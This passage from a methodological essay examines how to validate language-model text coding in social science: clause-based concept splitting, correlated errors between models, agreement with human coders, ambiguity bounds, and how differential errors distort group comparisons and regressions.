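The steps must follow this order, because a model cannot quote evidence for a component that nobody has specified, and a formula needs judgments to combine. Pita calls this procedure grain calibration, where the "grain" is how finely the researcher splits the concept. The researcher keeps splitting until each piece is a yes-or-no question, called a clause, that the model can answer reliably from the wording of the text.

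### Care in three clauses

Pita proposes three clauses for care: whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake and not just a negative feeling, and whether the writer takes an evaluative stance toward the suffering. For "They left that dog chained in the sun for three days. Disgusting", a model could answer "yes" to all three and quote "chained in the sun", "that dog" and "Disgusting".

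A statistical formula, logistic regression, then turns the answers into a probability. With 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no", it is

probability of care = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁ × suffering + *w*₂ × welfare + *w*₃ × stance)))

The weights *w* determine how much each answer counts. Suppose *w*₀ is −10 and the other three weights are each 4. A comment with three yeses then has a probability of 0.88, and one with two has a probability of 0.12. Now suppose *w*₀ is −2, the weight for suffering is 4 and the other two are zero. Any comment that mentions suffering then has a probability of 0.88. The table shows the results for three comments under both sets of invented weights.

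| Comment | Suffering | Welfare | Stance | Equal weights | All weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They left that dog chained in the sun for three days. Disgusting." | yes | yes | yes | care | care |
| "Two cyclists broke their wrists in the crash on Mill Road." | yes | yes | no | not care | care |
| "This budget is a crime. The housing market will suffer for years." | yes | no | yes | not care | care |

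In a collection where people almost always condemn the suffering they mention, both rules would usually give the same codes as human coders, but the weights show how the rules differ.

In Pita's procedure, the researcher fits the formula to human codes to find the weights, then compares the weights with the theory. If stance gets almost no weight although the theory makes it essential, the researcher rewrites that clause or splits the concept differently, and fits the formula again. If the formula keeps coding plain accident reports as care, the stance clause probably has too little weight. If two clauses nearly always get the same answer, the researcher may have split the concept in the wrong place.

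### What the procedure could establish

Pita's paper contains no data, and Pita leaves the demonstration to a forthcoming paper. There is some independent evidence that splitting a task helps. Abdurahman and colleagues had ChatGPT estimate people's psychological traits from their essays. When it estimated each trait directly, it did much worse than a smaller language model tied to standard questionnaires. When it instead predicted each person's answers to the questionnaire items, and the researchers calculated the traits from those answers, it did about as well as the smaller model on essays about everyday life. Its predictions improved, but that is not yet evidence that ChatGPT used the right features of the essays.

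Trager and colleagues' definition of care includes the virtues of kindness, gentleness and nurturing. "My grandfather was the gentlest man I ever knew" praises gentleness but mentions no suffering, so the equal-weights rule would reject it. The clauses for care can also admit too much. "He beat up his own brother. You don't do that to family" gets a yes on all three clauses, although the writer seems to object mainly to the disloyalty. Pita says elsewhere in the paper that a coder must distinguish care from loyalty, but none of the three clauses makes that distinction.

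If human coders had applied the definition correctly, the fitted formula's errors would expose both faults. The procedure therefore depends on the human codes it was meant to go beyond. Pita denies that fitting the formula just maximizes agreement, because the theory has determined which clauses go into it. That restricts what the formula can use, but the fitting still selects the weights that best reproduce the human codes. If the human coders reacted to the word "suffer", the weights will reflect that.

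The weights also depend on the collection. If nearly every comment that mentions suffering also condemns it, the stance clause adds almost no information and may get little weight, even if the human coders considered stance every time. A researcher who keeps rewriting clauses until the weights match the theory may eventually get a match by trial and error.

The model still answers each clause in a way nobody can inspect. It might answer "yes" to the stance clause because of the word "disgusting" in "The weather was disgusting and the dog got heatstroke". Pita accepts that models will answer clauses from surface features, and splits the concept until those features are good enough. A quotation lets a researcher check whether the text supports an answer, but it does not prove that the quoted words led the model to that answer.

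The formula computes the final code, so at least the last step is fully visible. If the cyclists' accident is coded as care, the researcher can find out which answer or weight was responsible, which an ordinary prompt does not allow. But this does not show how a model reached its codes under the old prompt.

Pita's central term, "theory-naive", also conflates two claims. By definition, a theory-naive model does not test the relations that the theory specifies, but the evidence mostly supports the weaker claim that researchers don't know whether models test them. The thought experiment has the same weakness. Only the boy has learned the difference between a warning and a consecration, so the robot's mistake may come from not having the definition, which a better codebook could fix.

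Messick also treats the substantive aspect less strictly than Pita does. Messick writes that validity does not "require any one form" of evidence, as long as researchers can defend the interpretation with the evidence they have. Cronbach and Meehl likewise list studies of process as one method among several. If a model's codes differ between groups of texts as the theory predicts, and don't follow the predictions of rival explanations, the codes have some construct validity even though the model's process is hidden.

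Human coders would also struggle to meet Pita's standard. Some coders on the Joint Research Centre's project relied on personal opinion or on the names of the codes, and in a speed-dating study that Pita cites, people and models misread the same cue. People can explain why they chose a code, but they may come up with the explanation after the decision, as a model may. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Replacing a model with people would not by itself supply the missing evidence of validity.

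### A cue that never fails

Suppose a model codes comments for care purely by their vocabulary, and in one collection that vocabulary appears in exactly the comments that express the intended concept. Every code is then correct, and any count, trend or correlation that a researcher calculates from those codes is the same as if the model had applied the intended concept.

A researcher cannot easily confirm that the cue never fails. If they check 300 randomly chosen comments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a collection of 100,000 comments, that would allow up to about 1,000 wrong codes.

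The method also matters when the researcher applies the same prompt to other texts, because a cue that works on one platform may fail on another. Trager and colleagues trained BERT on Twitter posts that people had coded for moral foundations. Its F1 for care was 0.75 on other Twitter posts and 0.43 on Reddit comments. Reddit comments are harder to code, but this explains only part of the drop, since a BERT model trained on Reddit scored 0.62 there. Cues that work only on Twitter may have contributed to the rest, as may differences between the two groups of human coders or in when people wrote the posts.

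## Whether agreement with other models or with humans establishes validity

Rerunning a model cannot expose an error it makes every time, so researchers often compare its codes with those of another model or a person. Agreement with a different coder is stronger evidence of validity than agreement between runs of the same model, but how much stronger depends on whether the two coders tend to make the same mistakes.

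### Why different models make the same mistakes

If two models each give the correct yes-or-no code to 80 percent of comments, how often they agree depends on how many comments they both get wrong.

| Errors the models share | They agree on | Agreed codes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance produces | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 80% | 88% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

Both models are equally accurate in every row. Agreement rises only because they share more errors, so the codes they agree on become less likely to be correct.

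*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three reasons why different models might make the same errors: companies train them on much of the same public internet text, use similar methods to adjust them toward answers that people rate highly, and build them with similar architectures.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same errors. It used multiple-choice questions because two models that are both wrong can still give different answers, which is impossible on yes-or-no questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time,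 compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this overlap may have causes other than the models' common origins. A question can have one tempting wrong option, which would attract people too. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the right answer will be marked wrong in the same way. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which could partly explain why the errors of accurate models look more alike.

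Measuring models' errors against a human rating or a real outcome needs even more care, because the shared reference can itself make the errors correlate. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. But a human rating that is two points too low makes both models look two points too high. If the human ratings contained as much error as each model's, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.50. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Three forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

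*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares models' wrong answers directly, though on only 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually did so with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are, but neither rerunning a model nor adding a second one would reveal them.

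### Two models from one company as independent coders

Some published studies nevertheless use two closely related models as independent coders. In *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* (2026), Ribeiro and Zutshi built a rule-based program that finds reports of improved health in comments on videos about low-carbohydrate diets. One person checked its output, and the researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both made by OpenAI, in place of a second person. They gave both models the same prompt and the same 28 worked examples. The table gives percent agreement and kappa for about 472 comments.

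| Question about the comment | The two models | GPT-4o and the person | GPT-4.1 and the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report a positive health outcome? | 94%, 0.77 | 84%, 0.30 | 87%, 0.33 |
| Is it first-person testimony? | 98%, 0.71 | 98%, 0.66 | 99%, 0.84 |
| Is the outcome definite? | 79%, 0.48 | 67%, 0.13 | 82%, 0.21 |
| Did the program pick the right health topic? | 82%, 0.66 | 61%, 0.11 | 57%, 0.08 |

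Ribeiro and Zutshi call the agreement between the models their strongest evidence of reliability. They infer that the task is well specified because "two independent systems, given the same instructions, reach similar conclusions". They attribute the low kappas between the models and the person to prevalence, since the person answered "yes" to about 90 percent of the comments on the main question. Prevalence lowers kappa, but it cannot explain why percent agreement was lower too. On the last question, the models agreed with each other over 20 percentage points more often than either agreed with the person.

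The models may have been right. Ribeiro and Zutshi found that the models applied stricter standards of evidence, and a person checking a program that their own team built might be lenient. But we can't tell from the agreement between the models whether they were right, because two models that were too strict in the same way would agree just as well.

In *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education*, Koike and Majima (2026) sorted utterances from simulated nursing conversations into six categories. Two nursing experts reached a kappa of 0.770 on 196 utterances, and two Claude models reached 0.742 on a separate sample of 100. Koike and Majima treat the similarity of these figures as support for using the models on the full dataset. But neither figure measures agreement between the models and the nurses. If both nurses coded "And how is the pain?" as an open question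 and both models coded it as a closed one, the members of each pair would still agree with each other on that utterance.

Using models from different companies helps but doesn't make them independent. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills in several languages, three models from three companies rated the same answers and agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.79 to 0.84. Three people agreed with each other at 0.67 to 0.72, and one of these people agreed with the models at only 0.59 to 0.69.

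*Rating the Raters* (2026) shows that agreement between models can be a poor guide to how well their ratings match people's. Nine models rated online comments on ten aspects of hate speech, and on nine of the ten they agreed with each other more than people did. On whether a comment was hate speech overall, the models' agreement (alpha) was 0.86, among the highest of the ten, but their match with the median human rating was the lowest, with an average weighted kappa of 0.70. Their alpha was lowest for references to genocide, at 0.55, but their average kappa was higher there, at 0.79. Across the ten aspects, alpha and kappa correlate at only about 0.3.

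### Agreement between models as a predictor

Measuring agreement between models is still worthwhile because it can help researchers decide which tasks to give them. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024), Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro repeat ten rating tasks that people had done in earlier studies. The models tended to agree more with people on the tasks where they agreed more with each other (rank correlation 0.65). The table gives the average alpha for six of the tasks.

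| Task | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Is the summary of this code accurate? | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Does the variable's name fit its value? | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Does the sentence state a cause? | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Did the change fix the warning? | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

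Ahmed and colleagues suggest that if models agree with each other at above 0.5, a researcher can safely replace one of several human ratings per item with a model's. They warn against replacing more than one, because models agree with each other so much that their ratings would inflate overall agreement.

Low agreement between models is more informative than high agreement. On the last task in the table, people agreed with each other at 0.80, but the models agreed with neither people nor each other, so a researcher could have learned that the models were unsuitable without paying human coders. Among the eight tasks above the 0.5 threshold, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.77, and the rank correlation falls to about 0.42. The models agreed with each other nearly as much about whether a summary was concise as about whether it was accurate, but their agreement with people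 was less than half as high on conciseness. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people also disagreed with each other about conciseness, so we can't tell from these data whether the models measured conciseness or something else.

### When people and models use the same wrong cues

Agreement with people is stronger evidence of validity than agreement with other models, because people are less likely to share a model's particular quirks. They can still share some, and this is hard to detect in most text coding because there is no outside standard to check against.

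Speed dating provides such a standard, because either both people agree to exchange contact details afterwards or they don't. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 four-minute dates and asked how likely each couple was to match. Four people rated 500 of the same transcripts, and other people watched videos of the dates.

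| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with itself, three runs (intraclass correlation) | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 with Claude 3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 with human judges | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with actual matches | 0.12 |
| People who read the transcripts, with actual matches | 0.13 |
| People who watched the videos, with actual matches | 0.31 |

The first three correlations are averages over several questions about the date, so they are not strictly comparable with the last three. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome also tend to be low. Since 23 percent of couples matched, even normally distributed scores that ranked every matched couple above every unmatched one would correlate with matching at only about 0.72. Dividing GPT-4's 0.12 by this maximum gives about 0.17, still well below its average correlation with the human judges.

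To find out why, Matz and colleagues measured features of the transcripts and compared the features judges seemed to rely on with those that predicted a match.

| Feature of the conversation | Correlation with GPT-4's prediction | With people's prediction | With actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Number of words | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Negations, such as "not" and "never" | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

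GPT-4 and the human judges both treated a pleasant conversation as a sign that a couple would match, but tone predicted almost nothing. Both also overlooked references to money, which were among the best signs that a couple would not match. Their agreement therefore came partly from shared mistakes about which features of a conversation indicate attraction. If the researchers had checked GPT-4 only against the human judges, these mistakes would have made GPT-4 look more accurate.

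The study is limited evidence about text coding because predicting what two people will do is different from classifying what they said. The transcripts also leave out glances and tone of voice, which the viewers of the videos could use. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 misread the transcripts. The shared reliance on positive tone is more relevant, because a team coding comments for appeals to authority could have the same problem. If both the human coders and the model respond to impressive titles, they will agree with each other but wrongly code "According to Dr Alvarez's receptionist, the clinic closes at five" as an appeal to authority.

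### The objection that human codes are not the truth

If human coders can make the same mistakes as models, they can also be wrong where a model is right, so a critic can object that a model's disagreement with them shows nothing about its validity. In the blind comparison by Liu and colleagues, an expert preferred human codes to models' codes only 51.5 percent of the time.

Nakamura and colleagues make this objection most fully. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow more than one defensible code. Comparing the model's codes with human codes cannot distinguish these cases. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is of the third kind, and offer three pieces of evidence from their replications of 14 political science studies.

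Recent models agreed with the three human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, so if that much disagreement makes a model unreliable, it makes each of the coders unreliable too.

The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the three human coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes", so it is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they didn't. Crowd-workers, who coded 20 texts from each study, were also more divided on the texts that split the models or the three coders.

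Finally, clearer rules reduced the disagreement. In one task, coders had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers rewrote the codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the people. The people may have agreed more partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but that can't explain why the models improved. Two small models, however, did worse with the longer instructions.

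*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) goes further and suggests that a model can be more accurate than the people it is compared with. Its model agreed with human raters 79.0 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other only 72.9 percent of the time. If a person is right with probability *h*, a model with probability *m*, and they make errors independently, then:

agreement between two people = *h*² + (1 − *h*)²

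agreement between the model and a person = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)

The figures fit if people are right about 84 percent of the time and the model about 93 percent. They fit equally well if people give the most common human answer about 84 percent of the time and the model gives it about 93 percent, even if that answer comes from a misreading of the rule. The calculation therefore shows that the model is closer to the typical rater than another rater is, but not that the typical rater is correct.

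### How far the objection reaches

The design of Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of models with people limits what the result can show. All 14 tasks had only two possible codes, and the human coders were the authors, who had not trained for the tasks. They based the codebooks on descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 13 coders. They partly addressed these concerns in two ways. They repeated the analysis for three studies with original codebooks, which gave similar results, and they compared some of their own codes with those of the original coders or outside experts.

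Matching human agreement is also easy when people hardly agree. For emotive rhetoric, the three coders had an alpha of −0.02, so a model that answered at random would have agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Similar agreement on such a task is a reason to distrust the human codes rather than to trust the model's.

The published averages also imply that models sometimes contradicted all three people. On the seven more reliable tasks, two people agreed on about 87 percent of texts. With three coders and two possible codes, they were therefore unanimous on about 81 percent of texts and split two to one on the rest. These shares, combined with how often the models matched a given person on unanimous and split texts, give a rough estimate that the models chose the opposite code on about 7 percent of the texts where all three people agreed, and on about 10 percent in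 the less reliable tasks. The averages include Mistral 7B, by far the weakest of the 13 models, so the best models probably did better. But 7 percent can matter for a rare code. If people unanimously find 10 appeals to authority in 100 comments and a model contradicts them on 7 comments, all 7 errors could be among the 10 appeals.

Disagreement among models cannot reveal errors that all of them make. The measure 2*p*(1 − *p*) is zero whether all 13 models agree with the people or all 13 contradict them. The low average of 0.075 on unanimous texts therefore shows that the models mostly agreed with each other there, but they may all have misread a few of those texts.

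### Bounds for ambiguous texts

If some texts have no single correct code, then neither does any statistic that depends on them. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of *N* comments are appeals to authority. Let *Y*ᵢ be the code for comment *i* (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let *A*ᵢ be 1 if the comment is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't. The lower end of the range counts every ambiguous comment as a "no", and the upper end counts every one as a "yes":

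lower bound = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ

upper bound = (1/*N*) Σ [(1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ]

If 100 of 1,000 comments are ambiguous and 170 of the other 900 are coded "yes", the share lies between 17 and 27 percent.

Reading all 1,000 comments to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using a model. The researcher therefore has several models code every comment and provisionally treats those they disagree on as ambiguous. The researcher then judges a random subset by hand and corrects the estimate. Suppose the models disagree on 80 comments, and the researcher reviews a random 200 of the 1,000. In those 200, the researcher finds 12 ambiguous comments that the models agreed on and 4 clear ones that they disagreed on. The models' disagreements therefore undercount ambiguous comments by 8 in a fifth of the collection, or about 40 in the whole. The estimated number of ambiguous comments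 rises from 80 to 120, and the range widens from 8 percentage points to 12.

The correction accounts for ambiguity that the models did not reveal, but the basic formula also assumes that every unambiguous comment has the right code. Suppose that 50 of the 170 clear "yes" codes were given to comments that only report health ministry figures, which the codebook excludes. A reviewer would not call these comments ambiguous, because the rule is clear. The correct range is 12 to 22 percent, but the formula still gives 17 to 27. Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. The hand-checked subset could also reveal the problem if the reviewer recorded the correct code as well as whether the comment was ambiguous.

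### Splitting errors between the task and the model

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the task, rather than set ambiguous texts aside. They used four coding tasks from education research with ordered categories, such as rating from 1 to 4 how grammatical a learner's sentence is. The reference codes came from the original datasets. Two graduate students who had not helped to create those codes coded a sample with the same instructions as the models. The students' agreement with each other ranged from an alpha of 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the task.

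Xu and colleagues reason that if people with the same instructions also depart from the reference codes, part of the model's error must come from the task. If people's error rate is *h* and the model's is *m*, they attribute this share of all texts to the task:

task-driven error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

The rest of *m* is model-specific error. Xu and colleagues apply the formula separately to errors that are off by one category, which often reflect a blurred boundary, and to larger errors, which suggest a misunderstanding of the concept. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the task-driven part changed by less than 1 percent on every task, and nearly all the improvement was in the model-specific part. Better prompts had a similar effect. They conclude that the task-driven part is a limit that better models and prompts cannot overcome.

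The distinction is useful, but the formula cannot establish it. The table applies it to invented error rates.

| People's error | Model's error | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the model's error falls from 40 to 30 percent, the formula attributes 9.5 of the 10 points to the model, no matter which texts it codes better. As long as people make far fewer errors than the model, the arithmetic keeps the task-driven part nearly constant. Its stability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it measures a real limit.

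The formula also uses only the two error rates, not which texts the errors fall on. Suppose that people and a model each miscode 20 of 200 texts. If they miscode the same 20 in the same way, the task or the reference codes probably caused all of those errors. If they share no errors, there is little reason to blame the task for any. The formula attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task in both cases. A better method would count the texts on which both made the same error and compare that count with the number expected by chance, which is at most 2.

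The human error rates are also imprecise. Each student coded 40 texts per task, and the main results use only 20 of them, so a single text changes a student's error rate by five percentage points.

Xu and colleagues' terms can also mislead. They call task-driven error systematic and model-specific error random, and they attribute the latter to causes such as poor tuning or technical instability. But an error specific to one model can still recur in every run. A model that marks every mention of a health ministry makes this kind of error. Another example is models' tendency to favor options that appear early in a list, shown in research that Xu and colleagues cite. Averaging repeated runs won't remove such errors, though a reader who takes "random" literally might expect it to.

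### Claims that survive fallible reference codes

Researchers who doubt their human reference codes can review them, but the review can make those codes depend on the models. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user pressures them to give up a position. Six models coded the manner of these responses and agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.66. Three people, including Parikh, agreed at only 0.46 on the same 50 transcripts. Parikh then reviewed the cases where people and models differed and added 113 codes to the human records. For 112 of these additions, at least three of the six models had already proposed the same code. Afterwards, Parikh's codes matched the models' majority at 0.83, a figure Parikh acknowledges is partly circular.

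The additions may still have been improvements. On two codes, they raised Parikh's agreement with another person who had never seen the models' answers, from a kappa of 0.33 to 0.83 on one and from 0.26 to 0.80 on the other. But they also changed the results of a test of whether a model represents the group better than one of its human members does. Four of the six models passed when compared with the original human codes, and none passed when compared with the revised ones.

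If the reference codes can be wrong, a model's error rate should be stated as a range. Suppose every text has one correct code, yes or no. If the reference is wrong on a share *r* of texts and the model disagrees with it on a share *d*, the model's error rate lies between |*d* − *r*| and *d* + *r*. In the earlier example of a thousand comments, the model disagreed with the human coders on 24 percent. If the human coders were wrong on 5 percent, the model was wrong on 19 to 29 percent. The model could have made no errors only if the human coders were wrong on all 240 disputed comments. The objection that the reference may be wrong is therefore strong against low disagreement rates and weak against high ones, provided that there is some evidence of how often the human coders were wrong.

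Without further evidence, researchers can't say which coder is better on a given code. They can say that "the model uses the authority code more often than these people did", but not that "the model over-codes authority". They can also report that a model and human coders differ in the same way on every run, because this describes two sets of codes without assuming that either is correct.

Comparing models can show that self-agreement does not establish validity, even without human codes. Suppose two models each repeat 98 percent of their own codes but disagree with each other on 20 percent of comments. If each comment has one correct code, at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent. *Who Writes the Codebook?* found the same pattern in real models, which agreed with themselves more than with each other.

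Self-agreement is even less informative if some comments have no single correct code. Two people may code "The WHO recommends masks indoors" differently, which alerts the researcher that the codebook needs a rule. A model that answers "yes" in all ten runs gives the same answer without such a rule, and its perfect consistency hides the ambiguity from the researcher.

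## What consistent errors do to research findings

Researchers usually use the codes to compare groups of texts, for example on how often they appeal to authority, or to test with a regression whether such appeals are associated with another variable. How much the model's errors distort the results depends on how common the errors are and whether they are related to the variables being studied.

### One misreading, two error rates

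Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 comments from a science forum with 1,000 from a parenting forum, and 30 percent of the comments on each forum are appeals to authority. The model recognizes every appeal to an expert or official, misses every appeal to a friend or relative, and produces no false positives. Appeals to friends and relatives make up 10 percent of the appeals on the science forum and 40 percent on the parenting forum, so the model misses a larger share on the parenting forum even though it applies the same criteria to both.

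| | Science forum | Parenting forum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of appeals | 30% | 30% | none |
| Share reported if the model misses 10% and 40% | 27% | 18% | 9 points |
| Share reported if the model misses 25% on both | 22.5% | 22.5% | none |

Statisticians call an error differential if its rate depends on a variable in the comparison, as in the middle row. Every rerun of the model repeats the false gap of 9 points. With 1,000 comments per forum, a standard test gives a probability of about one in a million that so large a gap would arise by chance, and collecting more comments would make the false result look even more certain.

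The model's overall agreement with correct codes wouldn't reveal the problem. In both the middle and last rows, the model miscodes 150 of the 2,000 comments, so its accuracy is 92.5 percent and its kappa is 0.81, but only the errors in the middle row lead to a false conclusion. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure errors separately for each forum.

Equal error rates also distort findings, but less than unequal ones do. If the true shares were 40 and 20 percent and the model missed a quarter of the appeals on both forums, it would report 30 and 15 percent, which understates the gap but gets its direction right. Unequal error rates can hide or reverse a real gap. If the parenting forum's true share were 45 percent, the model in the middle row would report 27 percent for both forums. If the parenting forum's true share were 40 percent, the model would report 24 percent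 for it, and the science forum would wrongly seem to contain more appeals.

### The same error in a regression

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula for this distortion. The paper is about models that stand in for research participants, but the arithmetic is the same for coding. Let *Z* be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let *ε* be the model's code minus the correct one. Then, in a large sample,

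estimated slope = true slope + Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*)

The last term is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. For the two forums it is −0.03 − (−0.12) = 0.09, the false gap in the table. In the paper's example, a model scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. Its errors average zero, so the overall mean is correct, but the slope is wrong by the full difference between the two groups' average errors.

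*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes what a researcher must assume to ignore such errors. If a model reads medical records to find adverse events, for example, the researcher must assume that its error rate is the same for patients who had an adverse event and those who didn't, for the treatment and comparison groups, and for short and long hospital stays.

Errors have a different effect when the codes are the explanatory variable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* simulates a regression of students' performance on how specific their goals were. Systematic error in the specificity scores left the slope at 0.49, while random error flattened it. A constant error, like that of the thermometer that reads two degrees high, does not change the slope, but an error that varies from text to text may change it. Camuffo and colleagues warn that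 systematic errors can exaggerate or reverse a relationship. In their demonstrations, prestige cues moved codes by 12 to 13 points, which would distort a comparison between sources that differ in prestige.

Averaging several runs reduces this flattening but not a false gap, which comes from the stable deviation *B* in the earlier variance decomposition.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

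In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested whether models' errors were related to who was speaking. They used 2,407 open-ended interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. The 19 codes in the test included religious aspirations, plans for a child's marriage and low ability to support a child's education.

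Three models coded English machine translations of the answers. They were ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them tuned for conversation. Each prompt defined a single code and gave four examples with reasoning. For comparison, Ashwin and colleagues trained a small conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding.

They then ran a regression for each coder and code to see whether 12 variables, including refugee status, parents' education, household income and the child's sex, predicted the coder's errors. The last column of the table counts the codes for which these variables were jointly significant at the 5 percent level.

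| Coder | Accuracy | Average F1 | Codes with related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 0.41 | 10 of 19 |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 0.29 | 8 of 19 |
| Llama 2, conversational | 85% | 0.27 | 8 of 19 |
| Conventional classifiers | 97% | 0.54 | 1 of 19 |

In 19 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The classifiers therefore did as well as anyone could expect, and clearly better than the models.

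These errors changed conclusions. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did, and the child's sex made no significant difference. ChatGPT's codes showed no significant difference between refugees and hosts, but suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons. Secular aspirations were also three times as common as religious ones in ChatGPT's codes, compared with 1.2 times as common in the sociologists' codes.

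The comparison probably favors the classifiers. Ashwin and colleagues held out 200 interviews from training, but the regressions cover 667, so they seem to include many interviews that the classifiers were trained on. The variables tested explained at most 12 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's errors on any code, so most of that variation was unrelated to them, but the related part was large enough to mislead. If the sociologists had coded refugees and hosts by different standards, the difference would have appeared in the regressions as the model's error.

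All three models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a retest of these interviews with newer models, so the count of ten codes may not apply to current ones. Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the problem would persist as models improved, but they could not test this.

### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 3, on a much larger scale. Their 37 coding tasks came from 21 published datasets and included judging the stance of a tweet and the ideology of a sentence in a party manifesto. Eighteen models coded the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven plausible prompts per task.

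The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a code was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with a regression, which they ran once with the human codes and once with the codes from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion from model codes as wrong if it did not match the conclusion from human codes about whether a difference was significant at the 5 percent level, or about its direction.

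| Source of codes | False difference | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two rates. The first is how often the model's codes showed a difference where the human codes showed none. The second is how often the model's codes missed or reversed a difference that the human codes showed.

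The row for random labels shows why it matters whether errors are related to the groups. Random labels are useless, but they rarely produced a false difference because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's codes were far more accurate but produced false differences about three times as often, as we would expect if many of its errors were differential.

High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed with each other, so a team can't infer from high agreement among its own coders that a model is safe to use.

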